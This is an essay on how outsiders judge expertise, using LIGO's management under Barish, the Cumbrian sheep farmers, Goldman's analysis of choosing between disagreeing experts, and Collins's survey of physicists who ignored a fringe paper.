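Barish's choice of a laser for LIGO shows how technical referred expertise can work. When he arrived, the plan was to use a gas laser that produced green light. In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), Barish recalls being convinced that this was not the best choice. Laser technology was advancing quickly, and the most promising lasers were solid-state ones, which industry could now build. They emitted infrared light, which is invisible. Specialists in interferometers, instruments that compare light from different paths, were used to small optics on a laboratory bench, where the lasers were green and the mirrors were easy to align. Barish did not mind working with invisible light because particle physicists never see their beams.

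Barish brought from particle physics the experience of working with a beam through instruments alone. From this he could judge that an infrared laser was usable, but not that LIGO would be better off with one. For that he needed to understand the target field: how much light the detector required, what existing lasers could deliver and how quickly they were improving. A short biography in *Board of Trustees*, from URA, a consortium of research universities, says that the solid-state lasers were more powerful than the argon gas lasers originally planned. Power mattered because, as Barish explained to Collins, a larger detector needs more light to keep shot noise down.

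Barish needed both kinds of knowledge to decide to change LIGO's laser. Somebody who knew only particle physics would have had no reason to change it, and somebody who knew only bench interferometers might have seen the invisible beam as a reason not to. Barish then asked three of the world's most advanced laser groups, in Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford, to work with LIGO, and their experts became the core of its laser group. He used referred expertise to judge what LIGO needed and relied on other people's contributory expertise to build it.

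Barish told this story about 25 years later, after LIGO had won him a Nobel Prize, and the people who had planned the gas laser might tell it differently. The contents list of Caltech Archives' *Interview with Barry C. Barish* includes the decision to keep the argon laser as an example of the project's failure to evolve between 1989 and 1994, but that is also his account. A laser specialist with no experience of particle accelerators could presumably have given LIGO the same advice. Barish's background seems to have helped more by removing an objection to the better laser than by giving him the reason to choose it. That is still useful, because specialists may not notice when a preference is only a habit.

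Sanders gives a second example in Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders* (1998), an oral history he recorded while LIGO was under construction. He and Barish had been building a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. On Sanders's first visits to LIGO, he and Barish decided that it would be "easier to do". The Super Collider detector had needed more money, a harder schedule and more complicated systems that were beyond the state of the art. But Sanders thought LIGO was trying to reach physical limits that the Super Collider experiments had not approached, so he was comparing how hard the machines were to build, not how hard the science was.

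Besides using the comparison, they examined the project's plans directly. Barish told the National Science Foundation, which was paying for LIGO, that he would not take the project on until he had examined its cost estimate, schedule and technical design, and could change them. The work took several months, and reviewers approved the new plan in the autumn of 1994. A newcomer can use this kind of review to find out where an analogy fails before spending money on it.

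Sanders had just done another job without any such understanding. For eight months in 1994 he led a group of twenty-five people investigating radiation experiments carried out on humans during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. "I don't know anything about biology," he said, "but we organized this thing." He had learned in physics how to organise an inquiry, but he did not claim that this skill let him judge the biology.

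### Work done to order

People can also contribute technical knowledge to a field without understanding it. Suppose LIGO's physicists pay a mathematician to solve a set of equations. The mathematician does not have to know what a gravitational wave is, because the physicists write down the problem and work out what the solution means for the detector. Collins and colleagues call this kind of contribution a *deliverable*. Their other examples are compiling a literature review and analysing a data set.

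The mathematics may be as difficult as anything Barish brought to LIGO, but it is a deliverable because the target field's experts connect it to their own work. They have to understand enough of the source field to ask for the right thing and use what they get. This is usually easy, because most deliverables involve general scientific skills that the experts already have. With technical referred expertise, the outsider has to make the connection, and so has to become fluent in the target field.

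Collins and colleagues illustrate the other extreme with a truck driver who delivers heating oil to a laboratory. The laboratory could not run without the driver, but nobody thinks the driver needs to know physics. Collins and colleagues argue that the only difference between the driver and the equation solver is sociological, since solving equations is part of science and driving is not.

This overlooks the fact that bad heating oil leaves the building cold, while a wrong solution can look just like a right one. The physicists must therefore either check the solution or trust the person who produced it. Someone who orders a calculation or program they cannot check is still responsible for fitting it into the rest of the work, but is much less able to do so.

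A person can also move from one kind of contribution to the other during a job. A mathematician who rightly questions why the equations leave out some source of friction has started to think about the detector, and will have to talk to the people who build it to do that well.

### What makes two fields near

The LIGO example suggests that how close two fields are depends on which aspects of them are compared. Particle physics and gravitational-wave detection both use large, expensive instruments that their builders keep changing. Barish told CERN Courier that engineers finish a bridge and leave it alone, while a physics experiment usually fails to do what its builders want, so they change the plan, sometimes during construction. In this respect, a particle physicist's work is closer to LIGO's than even an excellent civil engineer's is.

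The two fields differ more in how they handle data. Particle physicists use triggers, which select the collisions worth recording. LIGO has no triggers and records continuously. Its analysts then compare the data with general relativity's predictions for events such as the merger of two black holes, some of which are very difficult to calculate. Barish says he concentrated more on the technical side of LIGO than on the data analysis. His experience probably prepared him better to judge a laser than to judge a claim that a signal had come from two black holes.

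Fields can be close in several ways, which help a judge differently. Shared mathematics lets an outsider check a derivation, but not whether the equations describe the right thing. Familiarity with the instruments helps the outsider see what might break or drift. Fields also differ in how much evidence people expect before accepting a result, and an outsider with the wrong standard may reject sound work or accept weak work.

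Shared errors probably matter most to someone reviewing a paper or a plan, because the reviewer has to know where this kind of work tends to go wrong, and the finished text may not show it. LIGO's data contain what its scientists call "glitches", traces of events in the apparatus or its surroundings. A physicist who has spent years removing false signals from another detector would expect to find glitches, even without knowing what causes them at LIGO.

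Studying a similar subject is a poor substitute for this. The astronomers who did poorly in Collins's eight-question test studied the same sky as the gravitational-wave physicists. They might have done better as reviewers, but evidently people can work in one field and still know little about a neighbouring one.

### The sheep farmers and the wrong soil

Somebody has to decide what a problem is before asking which field is nearest to it. In Cumbria, the government scientists defined the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation. Wynne found that they based their forecasts on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it so that plants cannot easily take it up. The soil on the Cumbrian fells is acid and peaty, and the caesium there stayed available to the grass that the sheep were eating. A ban on selling sheep that was supposed to last three weeks went on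 for years.

The scientists had relevant general knowledge of radioactivity, and a great deal of it, but they did not know enough about the place where they were using it. According to Collins and Evans, they needed interactional expertise in sheep farming to use what the farmers knew. This would have given them technical referred expertise, with radiation science as the source field and hill farming as the target field. This account reverses the usual picture, in which ordinary people have to learn the scientists' language before they can take part.

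Collins and colleagues now use the term *target expertise* for the whole set of specialist skills that a decision calls for. Choosing that set is the job of technical formulation, and is itself a technical judgement. Nobody can tell from ideology or a vote whether the grazing habits of sheep affect how much caesium gets into their meat. But people need some knowledge of hill farming to realise that it matters, so experts who have left out a field may be unable to notice the omission on their own. They can at least ask the people who work with the sheep what the plan has missed.

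Sometimes no technical field can settle a dispute. In the 1990s campaigners prevented the disposal at sea of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation. Collins and colleagues say that all sides of the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological damage than dismantling it on land. But some opponents may have believed that the sea should be kept pure, and would have objected even if sunken installations gave fish a refuge from nets. Collins and colleagues regard keeping the sea pure as a legitimate political aim, as long as nobody presents it as a conclusion of marine biology.

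### When several specialties compete

A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* for American Scientist (2008) thought that Collins and Evans's idea of expertise makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant, but much less so when several are in contention. The reviewer's example is Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for birth defects, in lawsuits that led to a landmark Supreme Court ruling in 1993. Judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, people who experimented on animals, chemists who studied the drug's structure, or statisticians who pooled the results of earlier studies. Telling the judges to listen to those with contributory expertise would not have helped, because all these witnesses could have had it.

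The objection is too broad if it means that the scheme works only for one specialty at a time. LIGO needed specialists in lasers, mirrors, vacuum systems and electronics, and its managers had to decide between their demands. But the specialists were building one machine, so even when they disagreed they had a common aim and would eventually find out whether the detector worked. The sides in a lawsuit have opposite aims. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes how each side finds its own expert witnesses, who call the other side's witnesses hired guns, and the jury is left to guess.

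Technical referred expertise could still help with part of the Bendectin problem. The question was whether the drug had harmed human babies at the doses their mothers took. Epidemiologists study this directly by comparing the children of women who took the drug with those of women who did not. Animal studies and the drug's resemblance to harmful molecules are useful evidence only if such findings are a good guide to harm in people. Someone who has worked on the safety of other drugs may know how often such findings have been right, and can use that experience once they have learned about Bendectin.

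A judge cannot get this knowledge from legal experience and has to find the right specialist on drug safety first. The Owls, the panel that Collins and colleagues propose, may well choose the relevant fields better than lawyers would, but the reviewer's objection still applies because specialists from rival fields would all want a seat on the panel.

### A true lesson in the wrong place

The forecasts in Cumbria failed even though the scientists were right about clay. Barrotta and Montuschi (2018) argue in *Expertise, Relevance and Types of Knowledge* that typical expert judgements require working out how general knowledge applies to specific circumstances. Newcomers from another field are especially likely to get this wrong, because they learned a rule in conditions where it works, and the people who know where it fails may never have written that down.

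The same is true of lessons about management. Barish studied how engineers organise the building of a bridge, with a clear hierarchy and a fixed design, and says he could pass an exam in project management. He thought LIGO would fail if he simply followed the textbooks or ran it like a university physics department, so he used some of the formal methods and left the researchers alone where he could. Sanders thought that the way Robbie Vogt, the director before Barish, ran LIGO would probably have worked in the 1950s or early 1960s. By the 1990s, anyone who wanted hundreds of millions of dollars had to let the funders examine the work closely.

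In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "trespassers" for experts who pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, contrary to the results of medical trials. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skill to assess it, or both. Ballantyne accepts that experts will work outside their own fields, because many important questions need more than one field to answer them, but he wants them to be more modest when they do.

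Experts accused of trespassing may be right that their skills carry over, as Barish's did with the invisible beam, but they need a reason to believe it in the particular case. Someone new to a field is badly placed to judge what they are missing. Success in their own field can make this worse by giving them confidence that nobody in the new field has had a chance to test. Barish took a reasonable precaution by spending months going through LIGO's design, but an expert who gives a newspaper an opinion on another science has usually done no comparable preparation.

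Some physicists think this sort of caution goes too far. Collins told Boing Boing's *The scientist who studies scientists* (2011) that his theory confines expertise to people who know about a specific kind of problem, which "rules out most scientists". The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects to a similar statement in *Rethinking Expertise*, that scientists have little authority outside their narrow specialties. The reviewer says this could be true only if referred expertise had no value, a claim most scientists would strenuously contest. The reviewer would rather have a paper on gravitational waves refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass an imitation game, because the physicist would have experience of doing physics, basic knowledge of the subject, and general skills in mathematics, instruments and data.

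The reviewer is right that the book includes referred expertise in its table but then leaves scientists almost no authority outside their own specialties. The reviewer's argument is also persuasive for some errors. A physicist from another field could find a mistake in a derivation or a badly calibrated instrument that a sociologist who cannot follow the equations would probably miss. When the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about mathematics, which the organisers of Collins's first test had banned, the physicist said it was central to his work.

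The physicist would be less able to judge whether the paper had asked a worthwhile question or repeated an idea that the field had dropped. One of the two outside physicists who marked Collins's eight-question test gave almost random marks. This is only one marker, and marking answers differs from refereeing a new paper, but the result suggests that physics training does not guarantee that someone can recognise good work in another part of physics.

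Collins and colleagues' later definition of technical referred expertise avoids the choice by requiring both the physics and the fluency. A journal editor often cannot find a referee who has both. It would then make sense to ask the physicist to check the calculations and someone fluent in the field to judge whether the paper is worth publishing.

### Leaders who have done the work

If practising a kind of work makes people better at judging it, organisations should do better under leaders who have done that work. In *Make Your Experts Your Leaders*, a summary of her book *Credible*, Amanda Goodall, a professor of leadership at Bayes Business School in London, claims that organisations perform better when their leaders are specialists in the core business, such as teaching in a school or law in a law firm. She says the evidence holds across many kinds of workplace.

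In the basketball study, Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald used about 15,000 professional games in the United States to compare coaches' records as players with the results of the teams they coached some twenty years later. They found that former stars made the best coaches. Winning is an unusually clear measure of performance, which makes this study more convincing than most research on leadership. But club owners choose their coaches, and a famous former player may get offers from better teams or attract better players, so part of a coach's success may come from reputation rather than judgement.

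Goodall took the top 100 US hospitals in each of three specialties, including cancer and heart surgery, from a magazine's 2009 ranking and checked whether each chief executive was a physician. Hospitals run by physicians tended to rank higher. Because she looked at a single point in time, she could not tell whether physicians had improved the hospitals or good hospitals had been more likely to hire physicians. She said the study did not establish that physicians make better leaders. It also left out lower-ranked hospitals.

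Goodall's research on universities followed institutions over time, with data covering ten years for universities and fifteen for departments. She reports that the heads who had been the least successful scholars early in their careers went on to be the least successful leaders. Following the same institutions can show whether performance changes after a new leader arrives, but it does not solve the problem of selection, because a university that has already decided to improve its research may choose a distinguished scholar to lead it and increase its research budget at the same time.

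These studies are only partly about referred expertise. A basketball coach who used to play basketball is still working in the source field. The university leaders are a closer match, because a chemist who runs a university makes decisions about historians and engineers. Even there, the studies measure how well the institution did, not whether its head could tell good history from bad. A successful scholar might be better at recruiting other scholars, or at getting them to accept an unpopular decision. Collins and Sanders mention acceptance as one half of the director's problem, and a good research record could help with it without improving the director's judgement.

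Goodall advises organisations to train their best experts as leaders, and LIGO's history shows why the training matters. Sanders said that Ronald Drever had probably contributed more of the techniques used in the field than anyone else, but thought he was completely unsuited to a large project. At some point a team has to stop improving the design and build it, and Sanders thought Drever could not do that.

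## Judging the experts instead of their work

A juror who hears two medical witnesses contradict each other has no time to become fluent in medicine and has probably never practised a neighbouring science, but can still judge the witnesses. Collins and Weinel (2011), in *Transmuted Expertise*, argue that someone without sustained contact with a field can use what they know about people to choose between its experts.

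Judging experts instead of their work is called transmuted judgement. Collins and colleagues illustrate it with Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant in Cumbria. Nearby residents who remembered the plant's past secrecy doubted official reassurances about its safety.

If the plant's operator is unreliable, its reassurances should count for little, but that does not show that the plant is dangerous. The residents are left with whatever reasons they already had for thinking it safe or unsafe. The plant may be safe even if its operator has a history of secrecy, and an honest operator may wrongly believe that its plant is safe.

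### Judging without the science

Collins and Evans use "discrimination" to mean telling good experts from bad ones, or sound claims from unsound ones. *Ubiquitous discrimination* is the form everybody learns by growing up in a society. People use it to choose between politicians or salespeople, and they can use it to judge a scientist by whether she seems evasive or contradicts herself. Collins and colleagues consider it too unreliable to contribute to the technical phase of a decision. A person's manner may reveal that she is lying, but it is little help in detecting an honest expert's mistake.

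Collins values everyday judgement more highly in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (2018). He suggests that most citizens know roughly how much weight each kind of expert should have in each kind of decision, and that this knowledge helps to protect democracy against populism. The two views are compatible, because it is much easier to know that a cancer specialist should advise on chemotherapy than to know which of two cancer specialists to believe.

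*Local discrimination* uses knowledge of a particular place or institution, as the Sellafield residents did. It can be far more powerful than a general impression. If workers at a plant discover that their colleagues have been falsifying measurements and make this public, the experts will have to leave those measurements out of the technical discussion. The workers need to know only that scientists are not supposed to falsify data. Similarly, journalists who discovered that the tobacco industry was paying certain research groups gave everyone a reason to discount what those groups published.

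Outsiders can also mistake normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. Collins and colleagues think this happened with "Climategate", in which critics presented climate scientists' leaked emails as whistle-blowing. In their view, the affair revealed more about the public's poor understanding of science than about climate science. They accept that technical experts may have to decide whether a whistle-blower's finding is important. The outsider then relies on specialists again, possibly colleagues of the accused.

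*Downward discrimination* requires a little technical knowledge, enough to recognise someone who has even less. Collins and colleagues mention a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Someone who knows very little science can tell that this is wrong. Technical experts use the same ability to dismiss hopeless claims outside their own specialties.

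This works only when the judge knows more than the person making the claim. Judging honesty doesn't require that, since anyone can catch a Nobel laureate in a lie. But people are often wrong about how much they know. Someone who has read one popular book may dismiss a specialist's claim because it sounds absurd, and feel just as confident as the person who dismissed the radioactive crops.

*Technical connoisseurship* is the ability to judge the product of a skill one lacks. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* quotes the book's description of it as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". A householder who has never laid a tile can see whether the bathroom tiles are straight. Collins and colleagues now extend the idea to people who use cars and computers, because what users want is part of what makes a design good. Connoisseurs are good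 at judging the qualities that users experience directly, but much worse at judging hidden faults. The householder cannot see whether the wall behind the tiles is waterproof, and may not find out for years.

### When champions say it will be easy

Referred discrimination comes from having managed specialists elsewhere. Collins and colleagues describe a manager who has learned that scientists who champion an approach often insist that other people's ideas will not work and that their own is simple and ready to use. A skilled manager knows when and how much to discount such claims.

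This lesson should carry over to a new field, because people who compete for money and attention probably exaggerate in similar ways in most sciences. A newcomer could therefore avoid the common mistake of giving the project to whoever sounds most certain.

It is hard to know when not to discount a champion's claims, because sometimes the rival idea really is unworkable and the champion's really is simple. In his argument with Collins, Barry Barish called the remaining problems with LIGO's noise a matter of engineering. An experienced manager from another field might have heard this as a champion making his own approach seem easy. But LIGO later detected gravitational waves, after many more years of work, so a manager who dismissed Barish out of habit would have been wrong.

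Collins and colleagues do not explain how the skilled manager tells the two cases apart. The manager could find out how the champion's earlier promises turned out, which requires some local knowledge. The manager could also ask the champion what could go wrong and see whether the answer is specific, but someone who does not understand the field can only judge whether it sounds specific. Fields may also differ in how much people exaggerate, so a manager used to boastful scientists could discount claims too much in a field where people are more careful.

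### Goldman's two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed a harder version of the juror's problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines an outsider, whom he calls a novice, facing two apparent experts who make incompatible claims. The outsider either has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them enough to use them. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman wanted to know whether the outsider could have good reasons for preferring one expert to the other, and listed five possible sources of evidence:

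1. The arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the other's.
2. Whether additional experts agree with one side or the other.
3. What people qualified to judge experts think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded them.
4. Evidence that either expert has an interest or bias.
5. The experts' track records.

An outsider can use the experts' arguments in two ways. The direct way is to follow an argument, which means having good reason to believe its premises and to think they support the conclusion. Outsiders can rarely do this, because many of the premises are ones only specialists can check.

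The indirect way is to notice how well each expert argues. Suppose two epidemiologists disagree about whether a drug harmed babies. The second has a reply to every study the first cites, but the first has no reply to the studies the second cites. An outsider cannot tell whether the replies are correct, but the best explanation of the difference may be that the second epidemiologist knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. The outsider then has a reason to believe that epidemiologist's conclusion without having the epidemiologist's own reasons for it.

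Goldman admits that this requires care. A quick, smooth answer may show that an expert has thought about an objection before, but a well-coached witness can give one too. An outsider who counts replies also can't tell good ones from bad ones, which favours anyone who always has something to say, as AI systems generally do.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs, so it does not measure bias precisely. But an outsider who knows only who paid for each of two conflicting studies has a reason to prefer the independent one. Comparing interests does not help when both experts have something to gain,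 and it helps little when a whole field shares a bias, for example because everyone in it exaggerates the strength of the evidence to attract funding.

### When a second expert adds anything

Goldman objects to the seemingly natural method of asking other experts and going with the majority. Some of them, he argues, may only be repeating what others have told them, as a guru's devoted followers do, and a thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

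Goldman makes this precise using Bayes' rule, which says that evidence should change a person's confidence according to how much likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a first expert has accepted a claim. A second expert's agreement adds support only if

P(second accepts | first accepts, claim true) > P(second accepts | first accepts, claim false)

where P means "the probability that" and the upright bar means "given that". Dividing the left side by the right gives the number by which the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim. If the two sides are equal, that number is one and the odds stay where they were.

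Suppose the outsider starts with even odds that a claim is true. The first expert accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so this expert's acceptance multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1. How much a second expert's agreement changes the odds depends on how that expert reached the same view.

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing with the first if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing with the first if the claim is false | Odds after both accept | Probability that the claim is true |
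|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Always follows the first | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Usually follows, but catches some mistakes | 95% | 60% | About 6 to 1 | 86% |

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Someone who repeats all of the first expert's claims regardless of whether they are true adds nothing, and neither does someone who repeats 40 per cent of them in the same way.

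A minority can therefore provide better evidence than a majority. Suppose that, of seven equally reliable experts, five accept a claim and two reject it. If four of the five follow the fifth, the five together multiply the odds that the claim is true by four. If the two who reject it worked independently of each other and of the fifth, they divide the odds by sixteen. Starting from even odds, the claim then has a one in five chance of being true.

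Goldman argues, for example, that creationists would not become more believable by outnumbering evolutionary biologists, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders' opinions. To use this argument, though, an outsider has to know who relies on whom. Scientists often criticise one another, which is some reason to expect them to be partly independent. But Goldman points out that two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even when neither has influenced the other.

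Experts can also fail to be independent without copying each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, each 90 per cent reliable. Dawn uses one, based on how the bird moves its head, while millions of other people use the other, based on how it struts. Dawn says that a passing chicken is female and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely. Once one strut-watcher has spoken, the outsider can predict what the rest will say, so their agreement adds no evidence. Laboratories that share an instrument with an undetected fault would be in much the same position, as would AI judges that share a blind spot.

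### Coady's reply

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that opinions which depend entirely on another opinion add no support to it. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that siding with the larger number of experts is sometimes reasonable. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the reply with Coady's case of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's track record believe whatever the forecaster says about the weather. They may be good judges of forecasters even if they are poor judges of the weather, so their trust is evidence about the forecaster.

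A simple example shows how much this trust can matter. Suppose an outsider thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, then hears a forecaster predict it. The outsider thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is a good one, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. The prediction therefore raises the chance of rain to 65 per cent. The outsider then learns that the neighbours, who have not looked at the sky themselves, believe the forecast and follow only good forecasters. This raises the chance to 80 per cent.

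Coady is right that followers can provide evidence, but Goldman's formula gives the same result. Good forecasters are right more often than bad ones, so neighbours who follow only good ones are more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. From the outsider's point of view, they pass Goldman's test. The guru's followers fail it because they would believe the guru whether the guru was right or wrong. A thousand neighbours could convince the outsider that the forecaster is good, but they could not raise the chance of rain above 80 per cent, because a good forecaster is right only 80 per cent of the time. A second good forecaster working independently could raise it further.

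When most scientists in a field accept a claim, an outsider needs to know whether they checked it, chose carefully whom to believe, or just went along with it. Specialists often know this about their colleagues because they can use their knowledge of the field to judge them, which outsiders can't do.

### Credentials, experience and track record

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners give degrees to people who have mastered the methods the examiners think fundamental and who accept what the examiners regard as the basic facts. A credential is therefore only as good as the field that awards it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, even though their profession considered credentials important.

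Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to outsiders. He argues that outsiders can judge an expert's past answers even when they cannot judge the present ones, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be obvious to anyone later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can tell whether it works after the repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things is probably not guessing, especially when there were thousands of possible answers.

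Outsiders can then extend their trust to other people. If an expert has a proven record, the people that expert trained or recommends are probably good too. But an outsider who asks a bad expert whom else to trust may end up with a circle of bad advisers who vouch for one another.

Many experts have no record that an outsider can use. Jurors cannot investigate the witnesses' past predictions. A scientist who takes on only the hardest problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague who avoids them. Everyone can see whether an eclipse happens when predicted, but some research never produces a result that is visible to everyone. Until specialists agree on whether an effect exists, outsiders cannot count who was right about it.

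Collins and Evans rank the three criteria differently in *Rethinking Expertise*, putting experience first. They are mainly concerned with whom each criterion would wrongly exclude. Requiring credentials excludes people whose skills nobody certifies, such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Requiring a track record might exclude the farmers too, since they had never had a chance to be right or wrong about radioactive fallout on their hills. Requiring experience would include them. Collins and Evans treat experience as necessary for expertise, though it does not guarantee good judgement, because people can do a job badly for decades.

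The two rankings follow from different ideas of what an expert is. For Goldman, experts must know more truths about their subject than most people do and be able to use them to answer new questions, so the obvious test is how often they have been right. Collins defines experts as members of a group that has the relevant tacit knowledge, so even alchemists were experts in alchemy. The natural test is then how much time a person has spent doing the work among others who do it.

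Experience is the better criterion for deciding whom to invite to a technical discussion, because leaving out the farmers would do more harm than hearing one extra person. It is much less useful to a juror, because both witnesses usually have plenty of it. A witness's record of being right would help more, if the juror could get it.

### Whom people recognise as experts

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson (2025) objects in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, arguing that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. In practice, though, an expert whom nobody recognises will have little influence on a decision.

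In *Lay Theories of Expertise* (*Journal of Management Studies*, 2026), Keating and Walker investigated how people decide who counts as an expert. A lay theory of expertise is a person's own beliefs about what being an expert means. In three studies, they collected people's descriptions in their own words, analysed social media posts and asked people to sort words, and from the results they built a classification of the common elements of these beliefs. They then ran two experiments with managers.

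In the first experiment, managers were more likely to recognise someone as an expert when that person's conduct matched the element of their lay theory that was most active in their minds. So two managers could watch the same adviser admit to being unsure, and one could take it as a sign of expertise while the other took it as a sign of ignorance. The second experiment showed that such a match or mismatch can also change how other ideas, such as gender stereotypes, affect whom managers recognise as experts.

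These beliefs are fairly easy to shift. Walker (2024), in a research summary also called *Lay Theories of Expertise*, describes experiments in which participants watched a short video. One version presented a "practical" theory of expertise, and another presented a "Socratic" theory, named after the philosopher who thought himself wiser than others only because he knew how little he knew. People who saw the Socratic video were more confident in a humble expert, and more likely to recommend one, than those who saw the practical video. Walker says the effect may be temporary.

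*How humility can restore trust in expertise*, from emlyon business school, suggests that societies should strengthen the link in people's minds between expertise and humility, though it says this would not be a perfect defence against experts who claim to know everything. Strengthening that link would improve people's choices only if humble experts were right more often, and the experiments measured whom people trusted, not who was right. Collins observed that the scientists closest to a dispute tend to stay unsure while others become certain, which is some reason to think that humility is a good sign. But once people start choosing experts for their humility, those who want to be chosen have a reason to act humble, whatever they know.

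## Knowing which work a field takes seriously

Members of a field seldom have to judge one another by signs such as humility. They can use domain-specific discrimination, which is their knowledge of whose results have held up and which arguments ended years ago. An outsider who knows a specialist can ask them, but one who has only the papers must judge without this knowledge and may not realise it is missing.

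### A paper that ten physicists set aside

In late 2010 a physicist at an established university sent Collins a paper he had recently published. Collins gives him the pseudonym John Clapham in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. Clapham argued that LIGO, the billion-dollar search for gravitational waves, could never work because its light travels through a vacuum. He claimed that a gravitational wave would have a visible effect only if the light travelled through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass.

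The paper looked competent to Collins, and a gravitational-wave physicist agreed that it was "professionally done". Collins emailed it to a dozen scientists in the field and asked what they did with papers like this. Ten replied, most of them very senior. None had heard of the paper, one had heard of the author, and two had heard of the journal, *Progress in Physics*, which they knew for publishing work that could not get through normal review. None intended to study the paper further.

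Only one of the ten, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds. Years earlier he had calculated how such detectors respond to gravitational waves, and his results contradicted Clapham's. Collins points out that the calculation relied on assumptions that Clapham was disputing.

Collins used the replies and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) say that the first reason was Collins's own and the other seven came from the physicists. They argue that language models lack this kind of knowledge too. Collins also considered which of the reasons he could have used himself. He did not survey physicists from neighbouring specialties, so the answers for them below are inferences.

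| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could Collins use it? | Could a physicist from a neighbouring specialty use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training directs specialists to some literature and away from the rest | No | No, because each specialty has its own reading habits |
| 2. Subtle aspects of style | No | Partly, because some warning signs are common to all of physics |
| 3. Never heard of the journal | No | Partly, if the journal claims to cover physics as a whole |
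| 4. Never heard of the author | No | No |
| 5. Never come across this article or a similar one by the author | No | No |
| 6. The author has achieved little in science | No | Partly, but standards differ between specialties |
| 7. The paper and the journal keep citing the same few people | Perhaps | Yes, as a warning sign |
| 8. It is a typical attack on relativity, and physics finished with those long ago | Yes | Yes |

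Not having heard of a researcher is informative only if you would expect to have heard of them. Collins had not heard of Clapham or the journal, but he had no idea whether a physicist should have. An experienced physicist from another field, who read a draft of Collins's article, searched for Clapham online and found "no obvious red flags". The physicist thought an experimenter who studies solids and liquids would not find any either.

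Anyone can count citations, but it is hard to say how much self-citation is too much. Four of the ten physicists mentioned how often Clapham cited himself and a few papers in obscure journals, and one called the paper "only lightly coupled to the rest of reality". But another physicist told Collins that he had cited himself about as often as Clapham did in an article of his own.

Physicists from neighbouring specialties would find the objection about relativity the most useful. Several of the ten said that if Clapham's effects were real, other kinds of experiment would already have revealed them. Collins treats this as a matter of the argument's "sell-by date", after which a field stops listening, but it is also a physics argument that any physicist could understand. The specialists' advantage over their neighbours was probably smaller than the list suggests, because Clapham had attacked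 something that all physicists learn. A neighbour would find it much harder to recognise a paper that revived a discarded argument from within the specialty.

The survey shows how specialists dismiss a paper, but not how often they are right to. Collins sent them only one paper, which he expected them to ignore. He could have tested their judgement by also sending a sound paper by an unknown author in an obscure journal. They were very probably right about the paper he did send, since LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports that critics outside the field were offering other explanations for the detection within days, including in at least two papers on viXra, an alternative to the physics site arXiv.

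### Joseph Weber's 1996 paper

Joseph Weber founded the search for gravitational waves. In the 1960s he built room-temperature detectors out of metal bars and claimed they had picked up the waves. By about 1975 nearly all specialists had stopped believing him. In 1996 he and a co-author published a paper that connected pulses in his bars with gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from space. The discovery would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been real. When Collins asked around the field a few years later, he could not find anyone who had read the paper.

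An outsider who read the paper in a library could not have known that the field did not take it seriously. Its author had founded the field, the paper was technically respectable, and nobody had published a refutation because nobody thought it needed one.

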